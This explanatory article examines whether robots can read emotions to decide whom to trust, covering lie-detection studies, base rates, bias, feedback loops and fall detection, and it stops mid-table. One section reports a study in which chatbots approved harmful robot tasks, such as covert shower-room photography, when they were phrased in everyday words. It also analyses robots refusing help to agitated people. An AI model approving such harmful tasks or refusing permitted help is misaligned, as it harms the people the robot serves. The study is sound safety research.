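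The researchers then recorded ten people, five men and five women, playing against a computer, a human and a Baxter robot, which has a torso and two arms. Each participant played each opponent for seven minutes, for a total of 466 rounds across all participants. The researchers told participants that the opponent would analyse video of them to judge whether to trust their moves, but all three opponents guessed at random so that differences in skill would not affect how people played. The researchers ran the program on the recordings afterwards.

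The camera software could recognise five simple gestures one at a time, but it couldn't separate the overlapping movements of real people, so two human coders watched the videos and noted twelve kinds of behaviour, including smiles, laughter, eyebrow movements and glances to either side. The sequences they recorded agreed only 41% on average. The coders also guessed whether each player was lying and learned the answer after each round, as the program did.

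| Opponent | Program correct | Human coders correct |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 51% | 54% |
| Human | 51% | 54% |
| Robot | 58% | 53% |
| Overall | 53% | 53% |

An overall score of 53% over 466 rounds is about 14 more correct answers than expected from coin flips, and chance alone often produces a difference that large. The program was between 38% and 64% accurate on individual players, and it matched or beat the coders on five of the ten.

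Surendran and Wagner suggest that people's movements while bluffing are highly repeatable, at least over a short time, because the program could classify their moves. A score of 53% doesn't support that. They suspect the program did better with livelier players, who gave it more to record. The coders' disagreements may also have hidden real tells. But a working robot would need to detect these behaviours, and two attentive people often could not agree on what they had seen.

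### Pupils and mental effort

Another approach is to look for signs of the mental effort that lying takes. Liars have to invent a story and keep it consistent, and people's pupils widen when they make a mental effort. *Can a Robot Catch You Lying?* (Gonzalez-Billandon, Aroyo and colleagues, 2019) tested this with iCub, a humanoid robot about the size of a child. Participants watched videos of two robberies and then answered questions from a human "detective" and from iCub. They told the truth about one robbery and lied about the other to protect the robber, whom they were told to imagine as a relative.

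When participants lied, they took longer to start answering and their pupils were wider on average. Their pupils were also wider in front of the human detective than in front of the robot, and this effect was statistically much stronger than the effect of lying. A robot that compared the daughter's pupils when she talked to her father with her pupils when she talked to the robot might detect the change of listener.

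In 2021, a follow-up experiment turned the interrogation into a card game that iCub ran by itself. Thirty-nine people took part, and the analysis included 34 of them. Each described 12 cards with fanciful drawings, in two rounds of six.

The first round calibrated the robot to the person. The player secretly memorised one card and had to describe it in a "deceitful and creative way", while describing the other five truthfully. iCub guessed that the secret card was the one for which the player's pupils had been widest on average. It was right for 88.2% of players, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

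In the second round, players could lie about as many cards as they liked. iCub had two reference pupil sizes for each player, one from the lie about the secret card and one averaged over the five truthful descriptions. It classified each new description as a lie or the truth according to which reference was closer. If a player's pupils had averaged 4.0 mm for the lie and 3.6 mm for the truths (invented figures), iCub would classify a description at 3.9 mm as a lie and one at 3.7 mm as the truth.

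iCub was right 70.8% of the time. Players lied about 45% of the cards, so always answering "true" would have scored about 55%. The robot caught 57% of the lies and wrongly doubted about 17% of the truthful descriptions. Many players' pupils were narrower in the second round, perhaps because the players had relaxed, and this made their lies look like truths. For one player, iCub missed every lie. When the researchers re-ran the data and let the reference values shift after each card, accuracy rose to 76.7%.

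This is much better than the 53% in the other card game, and good evidence that pupils can help a robot recognise lies under the right conditions. But the conditions were very favourable. Players wore eye-tracking glasses in a room with covered windows and steady artificial light. They lied because the rules allowed it, and they enjoyed it, rating their fun at 4.59 out of 5. They also had to make up a description of a picture on the spot.

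That last condition may account for much of the result. If pupils widen from the effort of inventing a lie, a thief who has rehearsed a story may show little sign of lying. An honest daughter could have wide pupils because she is trying to remember whether the doctor said one tablet or two. The robot would measure effort correctly but misjudge who was lying.

The researchers who built the game suggest that a care robot could use the method to check whether a patient has taken his pills. If the robot repeatedly detects signs of lying, they recommend that it tell a doctor, and say how confident it is, instead of accusing the patient. They acknowledge that excitement, stress and light affect pupils, so the robot would need other information to interpret them.

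### What a century of polygraphs found

The polygraph has been used to detect lies from the body for longer than any other machine. It records changes in heart rate and other bodily processes while an examiner asks questions. Gonzalez-Billandon and colleagues mention accuracy figures of 81% to 91%. The most thorough assessment is *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council review for the US government, which used the test to screen staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories and elsewhere. The review was much more cautious about the polygraph's accuracy.

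The National Research Council reviewed 57 studies and concluded that polygraphs could distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". This conclusion applied to people who were asked about one specific event and hadn't learned to beat the test. The Council called the evidence as a whole "scanty and scientifically weak" and thought accuracy was almost certainly lower outside the studies. In laboratories, for example, people usually lied about mock crimes and had little to lose.

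The review's main explanation was that the test has poor specificity, since fear of looking guilty can speed up an honest person's heart as well as a liar's. The review also cites evidence that truthful people may respond like liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already believe they are guilty. This could create a feedback loop in a home, where a robot that questioned the daughter suspiciously might make her anxious and then treat her anxiety as confirmation of its suspicion.

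Liars can also prepare, and they have more reason to practise than innocent people do. People can deliberately change every bodily response that the polygraph measures through physical or mental effort, and in some laboratory conditions this was enough for liars to avoid detection.

The review did find some use for polygraphs, which may deter wrongdoing or prompt confessions if people believe they work. A robot with a reputation for spotting lies might have the same effect, whether or not it was accurate. But relatives who shared the belief might rely on the robot instead of checking the medicine cabinet themselves.

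### Nexi and the four gestures

The best evidence that a stranger's behaviour can reveal trustworthiness comes from experiments at Northeastern University and MIT, which the psychologist David DeSteno and his colleagues reported in 2012. In the first experiment, 43 pairs of students who had never met talked for five minutes, either face to face or by typed messages, and then played an economic game that they hadn't known about.

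In the game, each player had four tokens, each worth $1 if kept or $2 to the partner if given away. If both players gave everything away, each ended up with $8. A player who kept everything while the partner gave everything got $12. Players also guessed how many tokens their partner would give. Those who had talked face to face guessed about 37% more accurately, according to the researchers, so seeing a partner seemed to provide useful information.

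The researchers then looked for that information in the videos and settled on four gestures: touching the face, touching the hands, crossing the arms and leaning back. None of them predicted behaviour reliably alone. "There's no one golden-cue," DeSteno says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Who (and What) Can You Trust?* But people who made more of the four gestures together gave away fewer tokens.

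The effect was small. Four extra gestures went with 0.15 fewer tokens on average, or about one token fewer for every 27 extra gestures. The researchers had also chosen the four kinds of gesture partly by looking at which ones went with selfish play in these same recordings, which can make a chance pattern look real.

To test this set of four gestures, they used Nexi, a humanoid robot that researchers operated from another room. MIT Media Lab's *Human-Robot Trust* explains that even trained actors make gestures without noticing, whereas a robot makes only the ones its operators choose. Sixty-four people talked to Nexi for ten minutes. For about half of them, it made the four gestures, and for the rest it made other conversational movements. People who saw the four gestures liked Nexi as much as the others did but trusted it less, and this lower trust was associated with giving it fewer tokens.

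This second experiment is good evidence about how people interpret gestures, but it can't confirm that the gestures reveal selfishness, because Nexi had no intentions to reveal. The relevant evidence for a robot judging a human is still the first experiment, which linked people's gestures to what they did.

Lee, Knox and colleagues (2013), in *Computationally modeling interpersonal trust*, tested that link more directly. They trained a program to predict how many tokens each of 112 students would give, using the four gestures as made by the student and by the student's partner. They compared its average error with the errors of other methods:

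| Method | Average error, in tokens |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 1.46 |
| The students' own guesses about their partners | 1.00 |
| Always answering "two" | 0.83 |
| Program using the four gestures | 0.74 |
| The same program, also using the order of gestures | 0.71 |

The program clearly beat the students, who had spent five minutes with their partners. Always answering "two", the most common choice, also clearly beat the students, who didn't know it was the most common and tended to expect too little. The first version of the program was not significantly better than always answering "two", but the version that included the order of gestures was better by a significant 0.12 of a token.

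Even this small advantage may be overstated. Twenty of the 56 pairs came from the experiment in which the researchers had first chosen the gestures. Lee and colleagues also tested the program on the same students whose recordings they had used to find the useful patterns of order. They tried three kinds of additional information and kept the one that reduced the error.

They acknowledge that the meaning of gestures depends on the situation. In a separate experiment, they told 32 students that people gave one token on average. Smiling, leaning forward and keeping the arms open or in the lap went with giving more. When they added these friendly gestures to the program for the original students, its error rose from 0.74 to 0.83.

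Giving few tokens may not mean a person is untrustworthy, either. The Association for Psychological Science describes people who made the four gestures as cheating their partners more, but Lee and colleagues treat the same choice of how many tokens to give as a measure of how much the giver trusts the partner. A wary student might keep her tokens because she expects to be cheated. The four gestures also overlap with known signs of unease, and a daughter talking to a robot that controls her father's medicine could well be uneasy.

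The students didn't yet know about the game during the conversation, so they had no reason to hide anything. Scientific American's *Psychologists Uncover Hidden Signals of Trust* points out that judging trustworthiness becomes more complicated when people want to conceal their intentions. A thief at a medicine cabinet would want to conceal hers, and could learn not to cross her arms.

### AI lie detection in 2025 and 2026

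Newer AI has not yet made lie detection dependable. Markowitz and Levine gave four language models 700 written statements from five published collections, including interviews about cheating, courtroom testimony and hotel reviews. In half of the runs, the models first looked up passages from the research literature behind one of seven theories of deception. Across 39,200 judgements, the models were right 54.5% of the time with a theory and 54.6% without one, about the same as people.

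The choice of theory did change how suspicious the models were. They judged 32.2% of statements true with one theory and 88.1% with another. Adding a paragraph about lying to a robot's prompt could therefore make the robot much more or less trusting without making it better at telling who was honest. These tests used only text, which put theories about faces and bodies at a disadvantage, and stronger models were available by the end of 2026.

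An earlier project by the same two researchers included recordings of people speaking. Michigan State University (2025) describes 12 experiments with more than 19,000 "AI participants", meaning runs of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash playing different characters. When people described their feelings about friends, the model judged most of them to be truthful and was right in 57.7% of cases. When people denied cheating, it judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying. On one set of interviews, where human judges were right more than 70% of the time, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9% once the researchers used a realistic proportion of liars.

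Some results look better. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) tested models on three collections. Their accuracy reached nearly 80% on clips from real trials but was only slightly above chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends.

The trial result depends on what counts as a lie. The collection has 121 clips of 56 speakers, labeled on the basis of verdicts and exonerations (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025, in *SVC 2025*). An innocent defendant whom a jury convicted would count as a liar unless a court later cleared him. A model can also score well on such a small collection by learning what tends to accompany guilty verdicts, such as a type of case or a style of questioning. *DecepGPT* (2026) warns that small collections encourage such shortcuts. It presents a larger collection of 1,695 clips from versions of the television show *To Tell the Truth* in four countries, but the liars in it are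 contestants playing a game.

A fairer test uses people and settings that weren't in a program's training data. Lin and colleagues organised a competition in which 21 teams trained programs on courtroom and laboratory recordings, then used them to classify recordings from elsewhere. The winning program was right 62.4% of the time. Lin and colleagues don't give the proportion of lies in the final test, so the score is hard to judge. In the game-show clips used for the first stage, 862 of 1,049 statements were lies, so a program that always answered "lie" would have scored 82%.

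### When almost everyone is honest

Lies make up a far larger share of statements in most of these experiments than they do in a home. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) notes that researchers widely use an even split of lies and truths. With that split, if a detector correctly identifies 80% of lies and 80% of truths, then 80% of the statements it flags as lies are lies.

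Now suppose that a care robot receives 1,000 requests, of which 5 are ill-meant, and uses the same detector:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill-meant requests | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Well-meant requests | 199 | 796 | 995 |

The robot raises 203 alarms, and only 4 of them, about 2%, are correct. The detector is no less accurate than before, but honest people outnumber dishonest ones by 199 to 1. Wrongly flagging 20% of the honest people therefore produces far more alarms than correctly flagging 80% of the dishonest ones. At ten requests a day, the household would get about two false alarms a day and one correct alarm every 25 days.

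An 80% detector is also better than most that researchers have tested. About 1.7% of alarms would be right with the error rates from iCub's second round, and 0.6% with those of ordinary human judges, which is hardly more than the 0.5% of all requests that were ill-meant. For half the alarms to be right, a detector that caught 80% of ill-meant requests would have to clear 99.6% of the honest ones.

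The National Research Council worked through a similar example with 10 spies among 10,000 employees, assuming a polygraph more accurate than the evidence justified. If the test was sensitive enough to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also failed it. Setting the threshold so that fewer people failed reduced the false alarms to 39, but 8 of the 10 spies then passed.

An alarm still provides some evidence of ill intent, raising its probability from 0.5% to 2%, because the ratio in Bayes' rule is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. But given the harms assumed earlier for the medicine cabinet, the robot should refuse only if the probability of misuse is above one in six, so at 2% it should open the cabinet despite the alarm. The alarm would change that decision only if more than 1 in 21 of all requests were ill-meant.

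Checking the same person again may not help much. An honest visitor who sets off the alarm because she is always nervous around machines will probably set it off next time too, and the 199 false alarms may come mostly from a few people like her.

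## What goes wrong when a robot acts on a misreading?

A robot that uses people's feelings to judge whether to trust them can wrongly distrust someone reliable or well-meaning, or misplace its trust in someone it should have doubted. If the robot controls access to a medicine cabinet, wrongful distrust could leave a sick man without his tablets. Misplaced trust could give them to a thief, or to a daughter who is mistaken about the dose.

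### Refusing someone who needs help

In the earlier cabinet example, refusing a genuine request was assumed to cause 20 units of harm, and opening the cabinet to someone who misuses the drugs 100. Suppose the robot refuses whenever the 80% detector raises an alarm. Among 1,000 requests, 5 of them ill-meant, it refuses 199 honest people, causing 3,980 units of harm, and lets one ill-meant request through, causing another 100. A robot that ignored the detector and opened the cabinet for everybody would cause 500. Acting on the alarms therefore does about eight times as much harm as ignoring them, even though each misuse counts five times as much as each refusal.

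That calculation assumes that all honest people are equally likely to set off the alarm. But the people in the most trouble are often the most agitated. Suppose one honest request in 20 is an emergency, and that 90% of people in an emergency seem agitated, compared with 10% of everyone else. A robot that refuses agitated people would then refuse 90% of the emergencies, even though it would refuse only 14% of honest requests overall.

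A woman running from a violent partner may reach the lobby of her building breathless and shouting, and a robot that controls the door could easily take her for an attacker and keep it locked. A man with chest pain may be so frightened that the robot puts his demand for an ambulance down to panic and doesn't call one.

Refusing also makes the mistake harder to discover. If the robot keeps the cabinet shut, it cannot observe what the daughter would have done with the tablets, so its record will list her as suspicious and contain no evidence that she was honest.

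Better emotion recognition would not prevent all of these refusals. Leiden University's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026) describes a scenario that the philosopher Alexandra Prégent invented to ask what would happen if the technology worked as intended. A hospital's system flags a surgeon as emotionally unstable just before an operation, and her employer stops her from operating. She is going through a divorce and is worried about one of her children, but she insists that she can do the operation. The system detects her distress correctly, but her employer mistakenly treats distress about her family as evidence that she can't do her job.

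### Obeying someone who seems calm

Misplaced trust can be harder to notice than wrongful distrust. A visitor the robot refuses can complain, but one it wrongly obeys may have good reason to keep quiet or may not know that anything is wrong. The family might find out only when the tablets run short or the father falls ill.

Some people can fake calm, but a person who is sincerely calm can also mislead the robot. A nurse at the end of a double shift may misread a label without showing any doubt. The robot may then skip reading out the prescribed dose because her steady voice has earned her a score of 0.8. That check would have worked whatever she felt, and her voice contains no information about the dose.

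Language models can also approve harmful orders without considering anyone's feelings. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested four chatbots available in December 2023. They told each chatbot to imagine a language model controlling a robot with arms, then asked it to rate tasks as acceptable or unacceptable, and as feasible or impossible. The tasks included ordinary chores and 31 harmful acts, such as theft, blackmail and poisoning.

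| Chatbot | Harmful tasks it rated acceptable |
|---|---|
| HuggingChat, running Llama 2 | 10 |
| ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 | 8 |
| Google's Gemini | 3 |
| Microsoft's Copilot | 1 |

All four chatbots approved taking mobility aids from their users without permission. Their answers depended heavily on how a task was worded. All of them rejected "sexual predation" by name, but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. A robot may therefore be more likely to obey a harmful order in everyday words than one that names the crime. The risk is greater if the robot also counts a relaxed manner in the speaker's favour.

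By Azeem and colleagues' strict standard, a single failure makes a model unsafe for a general-purpose robot. Their paper has since appeared in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*, and King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) presents the paper's findings as applying to popular models in general. But the researchers ran each task only once under each version of the prompt, without a physical robot, and the chatbots they tested are now three years old. The results show how a plainly worded order can get past a model's safeguards, but they don't measure how often a robot sold in 2026 would obey such an order.

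One of the harmful tasks was to sort people by their current emotion. Azeem and colleagues classed it as impossible, because scientists dispute whether emotions fall into fixed types that a machine could identify, but ChatGPT, Copilot and HuggingChat rated it feasible. A developer who asked any of the three whether a robot could do this would have got a misleadingly confident answer.

### What a body adds

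A robot that misjudges somebody can act on the mistake in the room they share, whereas a person misjudged by a chatbot may get a bad answer but can close the window.

| What the robot does | What can happen if it has misread the person | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds medicine, a key or a phone call | Help comes late or not at all | Harm during the delay |
| Blocks a doorway | Someone who urgently needs to leave is trapped | An injury from trying to get past |
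| Moves closer | A frightened person becomes more frightened | A collision or a fall |
| Summons other people | Relatives, guards or police arrive expecting trouble | Whatever they do before they learn of the mistake |

Even a kind response can be risky. A robot that correctly detects a woman's fear and moves closer to comfort her makes things worse if she is afraid of the robot. The risk also depends on the robot's size. The K5, a security robot made by the American company Knightscope, weighs almost 400 pounds, and one struck a toddler in a Silicon Valley shopping mall, according to NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019).

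Time also affects whether an action is reversible. A robot that refuses to open a cabinet can open it a minute later, usually with little harm, but that delay matters a great deal during a severe allergic reaction. After a robot calls the police, it no longer controls what happens next.

### Incidents with robots and screening systems

NBC News reported on another K5, which patrolled a park in Huntington Park, California, with the word "POLICE" on its body. When a fight broke out, Cogo Guebara ran to the robot and pushed its emergency button several times. The robot told her to "step out of the way" and continued along its route, pausing now and then to ask visitors to keep the park clean. Someone with her dialled 911, and about 15 minutes later, after the fight was over, an ambulance took away a woman with a bleeding head.

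The robot's button called Knightscope because the police department had not yet connected it to its own system, not because the robot had judged Guebara untrustworthy. Still, the incident shows what it is like for a frightened person to ask a robot for help and get none, and how someone else can be harmed as a result. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 77* lists both Guebara and the injured woman as people the robot allegedly harmed.

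The response to a false alarm can be hard to call off. In October 2025, a gun-detection system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student who was holding a bag of Doritos. According to Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*, school officials looked at the footage, recognised the bag and cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but police still came. According to a lawsuit by four students, at least six patrol cars arrived, some officers had drawn their guns, and the students were handcuffed. An official inquiry found no bias in the system. It blamed how the school had delegated authority and noted that the principal had apparently never been trained on the tool.

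Facial recognition has also led people to treat innocent strangers as suspects. In November 2026, Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* reported that staff at a London supermarket had confused a shopper, Monia Indge, with someone the Facewatch system had flagged, escorted her out and banned her from all the chain's shops. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) blames police in the Florida city for treating possible matches as grounds for arrest instead of investigating them independently.

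These harms were real, but the systems involved were built to detect weapons or match known faces, not to read emotions. The incidents are evidence of what people do after a machine raises a false alarm, but not of how often an emotion-reading robot would raise one. The case for expecting similar harm from such robots rests on the error rates in the earlier sections. If anything, an emotional misreading would be harder to correct. The school officials could see that the object was a bag of crisps, and Indge could in principle prove who she was, but the daughter has no document to prove that her hands are shaking for an innocent reason.

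There is some demand for systems that would carry this risk. In Leiden University's *AI and emotion recognition* (2025), Prégent mentions employers who want to know how trustworthy a person is and security companies that might want to flag people before they become aggressive.

### How questioning can create the evidence

In the feedback loop described earlier, a robot's questions cause anxiety that it then counts as evidence, so its suspicion could grow quickly.

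Suppose the prior odds that a visitor has bad intentions are 1 to 99, and that agitation is three times as likely in someone with bad intentions as in someone without them. The robot sees that the daughter is agitated and correctly multiplies the odds by 3. It then asks who she is and why she wants the tablets at this hour. She becomes more upset, and the robot multiplies by 3 again. The same thing happens twice more.

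| Reading | Robot's odds of ill intent | Robot's probability | Probability the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 99 | 1% | 1% |
| First | 3 to 99 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Second | 9 to 99 | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Third | 27 to 99 | 21.4% | 2.9% |
| Fourth | 81 to 99 | 45% | 2.9% |

After four rounds, the robot puts the chance that the daughter means harm at almost one in two, though it has learned nothing new since the first round. Under the earlier threshold of one in six, it would open the cabinet after the second reading but refuse after the third.

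The mistake is in reusing the number 3. That ratio came from comparing ill-meaning and well-meaning people whom nobody had questioned. For the second reading, the robot needs a different ratio:

p(agitated after questioning | ill-meant, already agitated) / p(agitated after questioning | well-meant, already agitated).

If a suspicious machine upsets nearly everyone who is already upset, both probabilities are close to 1, so their ratio is too. The odds should then stay at 3 to 99.

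The robot could make the same mistake without asking anything. If it counted each second of trembling hands as a separate reading, four seconds would also raise its estimate to 45%. Questioning makes the error worse because it keeps the person agitated. The error can also carry over to later visits. If the robot starts the daughter's next visit at 45%, a single agitated moment raises its estimate to 71%, which is high enough to refuse even in the suspected heart attack, where the threshold was 50%.

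This loop is projected from the arithmetic, but experiments support the part in which a robot's behaviour can make people warier. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, had 50 people talk and make decisions with a Pepper robot. Sometimes the robot gave sound advice, and sometimes it interrupted them or pushed illogical suggestions. These errors reduced people's trust in the robot and its influence on their decisions, whether it gestured and nodded or stayed still.

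When the robot was expressive and made errors, people's oxytocin levels rose. This hormone is best known for its role in bonding, but here the people with higher levels trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. Ayaz and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign of suspicion. A program that took oxytocin as a sign of affection would have mistaken these people's distrust for fondness, which shows how easily software could misread a bodily signal. The study didn't test whether the robot would have mistaken their wariness for bad intentions.

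### Meeting the same robot every day

Emotion recognition is less accurate for some groups than for others, and a small difference in error rates becomes a large difference in treatment when people depend on the same robot every day. Two equally honest carers might each ask the robot to open the cabinet ten times a week. If it mistakes calm for agitation in 5% of the first carer's requests and 15% of the second's, the first has about a 60% chance of a week without a false alarm, and the second about 20%. Over 46 working weeks, the first would face about 23 false alarms and the second about 69.

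The second carer might start each round earlier to allow for questions, or get a reputation for being slow. A manager who read the robot's log might conclude something was odd about her. The resident has even less choice, because an old man can't leave his own flat as easily as a shopper who objects to a shop's cameras can go elsewhere.

Unequal treatment can also have causes other than misread emotions. Azeem and colleagues tested whether language models would assign people different levels of trust based on a single word about them. They used GPT-3.5 and a small open model, Mistral 7B, with a common robotics method in which the robot picks the option that the model rates as the most likely way to complete a sentence. One prompt described a manufacturing robot that had to rate its trust in a co-worker as low, medium or high. The researchers varied the co-worker's description using terms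 for gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age.

GPT-3.5 chose low trust for people described as "gypsy", "blind", "mute" or "paralyzed". Mistral gave low trust a probability of about 0.35 for almost everyone, but low trust was its most likely answer for Black, Brown and African American people, for "mute" and "nonspeaking" people, and for ten nationalities, including Nigerian, Iraqi and American. When another prompt asked for a judgment of security risk, Mistral rated Muslim, Jewish, Palestinian, deaf and trans people, among others, as high risk. GPT-3.5 put the probability of high risk close to zero for nearly everyone, but at about 0.5 for Iraqi people.

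Some of these results seem to depend on a word's connotations. GPT-3.5 predicted that a "gypsy" would have a dirty room but not that a "Romani" person would, though the words refer to the same people. Not every result disadvantaged minorities. When the models set priorities for a rescue robot, they tended to give the lowest priority to groups such as white and able-bodied people. The prompts described each person only by group, so the models had only a stereotype to go on. A real robot would usually have more information, but Azeem and colleagues point out that it could pick up such descriptions from conversation or guess them from a camera image.

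GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B are old, but more recent work has found that models' judgements of people still vary with appearance. Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026), in *StylisticBias*, generated 500 realistic faces, all with neutral expressions, and edited them one feature at a time. Six open models then had to choose between pairs of words for each person, such as "trustworthy" or "untrustworthy" and "stable" or "anxious". The score φ for a pair is the share of repeated runs in which the model chose the favourable word, and the effect of an edit is

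Δ = φ(edited image) − φ(original image).

If a model chose "trustworthy" in 9 of 12 runs for the original image and 6 of 12 for the edited one, Δ would be −0.25.

Among the original faces, age and body type had the largest average effect across all 25 word pairs, with the models rating elderly and obese people less favourably. Among the edited faces, clothing had the largest effect, and worn or damaged clothes lowered scores more than smart clothes raised them. A daughter who rushes over at midnight in worn clothes could therefore make a worse impression before the robot reads her expression.

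The effects on trust were probably modest. Differences between age groups averaged 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 0.5. Judgements about personality and relationships, which include trustworthiness, shifted much less than those about wealth and style. Larger models reacted less strongly, though to much the same features. All six models were small by current standards, so leading models may do better.

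It is also hard to predict which group will lose out. The models that Kolli and colleagues tested judged elderly faces less favourably, but some of those in Lerman and Dover's study consistently favoured older and male loan applicants. The models in that study also made more consistent decisions than people did, which is a problem when the decisions are biased. A resident who gets a prejudiced nurse one day may get a fair one the next, but a robot would repeat the same bias every day.

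### Learning to look calm

People who depend on a robot will probably try to work out what it responds to. When the button failed in Huntington Park, Guebara thought the robot might need to see her face, so she crouched in front of its camera while the fight went on. She was wrong about how it worked, and the attempt wasted time in an emergency. A Knightscope executive told NBC News that the robots deter crime partly because the public is unsure what they can do. That uncertainty may also lead innocent people to change their behaviour in ways that don't help them.

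The obvious way to adapt to a robot that doubts agitated people is to act calm. The daughter might stop at the door to steady her breathing, and a carer who has just had bad news might practise a cheerful voice in the lift. Prégent worries about this loss of control over what people reveal. In her dissertation, *Emotional privacy*, she argues that people need to control how they express feelings to present themselves to others and cooperate with them. In *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies* (2026), she warns of "affective auditing" and argues that greater accuracy does not straightforwardly justify using the technology and may sometimes be a reason to restrict it.

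Even an accurate robot could harm honest people. In Prégent's thought experiment, the surgeon was honest, but an accurate reading still forced her to explain her divorce to her employer. How people would behave after years with such a robot is also a projection, though the polygraph research shows that people can learn to control the bodily responses a machine measures.

Acting calm would also change how strongly agitation suggests ill intent. Suppose 60% of ill-meaning visitors and 20% of well-meaning ones seem agitated, which gives the ratio of 3 used above. If well-meaning visitors learn to hide their agitation half the time, their figure falls to 10% and the ratio rises to 6. A robot that updated its figures would then double the odds of ill intent it assigned to an honest person who seemed agitated, only because other people had got better at hiding their agitation. People in severe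 pain or with dementia would be among the least able to adapt. If ill-meaning visitors also learned to seem agitated only 10% of the time, the ratio would fall to 1 and the reading would be useless.

The old man himself might learn that a shaking voice brings questions and delays, and try to ask for his tablets in a steady voice, even on a night when he has chest pain. The robot would then open the cabinet right away, read him as calm, and detect no reason to call an ambulance.

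## When should a robot take feelings into account, and what else could it go by?

A robot could avoid many of these mistakes by ignoring feelings and treating the daughter the same way whether she was calm or shaking. But it would then miss some dangers that only her behaviour might reveal.

### The case for noticing distress

Suppose the woman at the cabinet is the daughter, has permission to open it and has never misled the robot, but a man in the hallway has threatened to hurt her father unless she fetches the drugs. Her face, access code and record would all be in order, and her fear might be the only sign of trouble. A robot that ignored how people seem could also give tablets to someone who was drunk, or to a father so confused by an infection that he had forgotten taking them an hour earlier. If a man having a heart attack asked for a glass of water, it might bring him the water and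 do nothing else.

People use such cues with one another all the time. Wagner and Briscoe explain that people form impressions by quickly placing others in categories, without waiting to see each trait. They warn that patients may not want an assistive robot that doesn't react to changes in their mood or behaviour, and may even injure themselves trying to stop it from helping.

Some people also don't ask for help when they need it. *From Companion to Guardian* (Meng, Sandoval and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which many older people with an alarm pendant didn't press it during a real emergency because they didn't want to burden anyone. A robot that helped only when asked would leave people like them without help.

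The simulation by Kuzmenko and Shvai seems to support taking people's feelings into account. The simulated robot obeyed a risky command and caused harm in 1.7% of cases when it could see a person's valence and arousal, and in 3.1% when it couldn't. In harder tests with unfamiliar simulated people, the rates were 9.9% and 12.0%.

But valence in this simulation mostly reflects how the robot has refused earlier commands. It rises after a sympathetic refusal and falls after a blunt one, and it doesn't depend on whether the person is confused or under threat. The robot also receives the numbers directly, so it never misreads anyone. Among the hand-written rules that Kuzmenko and Shvai tested, one based only on risk allowed harm in 25.8% of cases, and one that also used valence and the person's trust allowed it in 25.9%. But the second rule left the simulated people more trusting (0.42 against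 0.26, on a scale from 0 to 1). Feelings may therefore be more useful for choosing how a robot should refuse than for deciding when it should.

### Drowsy drivers and a robot dog

Many dangers a robot might miss have more direct signs than emotion. A drunk person slurs, a confused person can't say what day it is, and someone who has collapsed is lying on the floor.

Meng and colleagues built a robot dog that looks for signs of this kind. It watches for a sudden fall, for someone lying down for five seconds and for eyes closed for five seconds, and it listens for phrases such as "I feel dizzy". Each sign counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the program adds them up, with a maximum of 1:

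R = 0.55 × fall + 0.35 × lying + 0.25 × eyes closed + 0.50 × distress phrase.

When it detects a sign, the robot stops, raises its body slightly, asks "Are you okay?" and waits for an answer. A fall alone scores 0.55, and the robot waits 60 seconds. If the person's eyes then close, the score rises to 0.80 and the wait drops to 40 seconds. A fall followed by lying down scores 0.90, and the wait is 20 seconds. If nobody answers in time, the robot sounds an alarm and alerts other people. Saying "okay" ends the check, and saying "help" triggers the alarm at once.

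The robot followed these rules correctly in 105 automated trials and 25 staged ones. One researcher performed all the staged falls and naps in front of a fixed camera, so the trials don't show how accurately the system would detect an emergency in an older person's home, or whether it would help anyone. The researchers chose the weights by hand. Adding them up can count the same event twice, because a person who falls usually ends up lying down.

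Driver monitoring has a similarly narrow target and a much longer history. A camera behind the steering wheel can measure PERCLOS, the share of time that a driver's eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupils. The link with danger is simple, because a sleeping driver can't steer or brake. Researchers can also check the measure against how often a tired person misses a signal in a reaction-time test or drifts out of lane, which is better evidence than onlookers' opinions. The makers of an anger detector for the same car would have to show that it identifies anger correctly and that this driver's anger makes a crash more likely.

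Drowsiness detection still makes mistakes. Sunglasses can hide the eyes, a glance at the dashboard lowers the eyelids, and some people's eyelids droop when they are wide awake. But the usual warning is a chime and a suggestion to take a break, so a false alarm does little harm. The European Union has required drowsiness warnings in all new cars since July 2024.

The same signal can mean different things in different places. Closing your eyes for five seconds is dangerous when driving at 100 kilometres an hour, because the car travels about 140 metres in that time, but on a sofa it's probably the start of a nap. Meng and colleagues expect dozing to cause false alarms, since the robot raises the full alarm a minute later if a sleeper doesn't hear its question.

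### Helping or refusing

Whether a robot should use an emotion reading depends heavily on what it will do with it. If the daughter seems agitated, the robot could offer to read out the dose or call a nurse, and she could say no. If it instead kept the cabinet shut or reported her to someone, she would have to deal with the consequences of any mistake in the reading.

Derner's CATWAY assigns a cost to each choice a robot might make, including asking a question. Refusing a clear instruction costs 4 and carrying out an unsafe one costs 20. This is the same ratio as the 20 and 100 units of harm assumed for the medicine cabinet, so multiplying Derner's figures by five gives a matching set:

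| What the robot does | Harm if the request is well-meant | Harm if it is ill-meant |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the cabinet | 0 | 100 |
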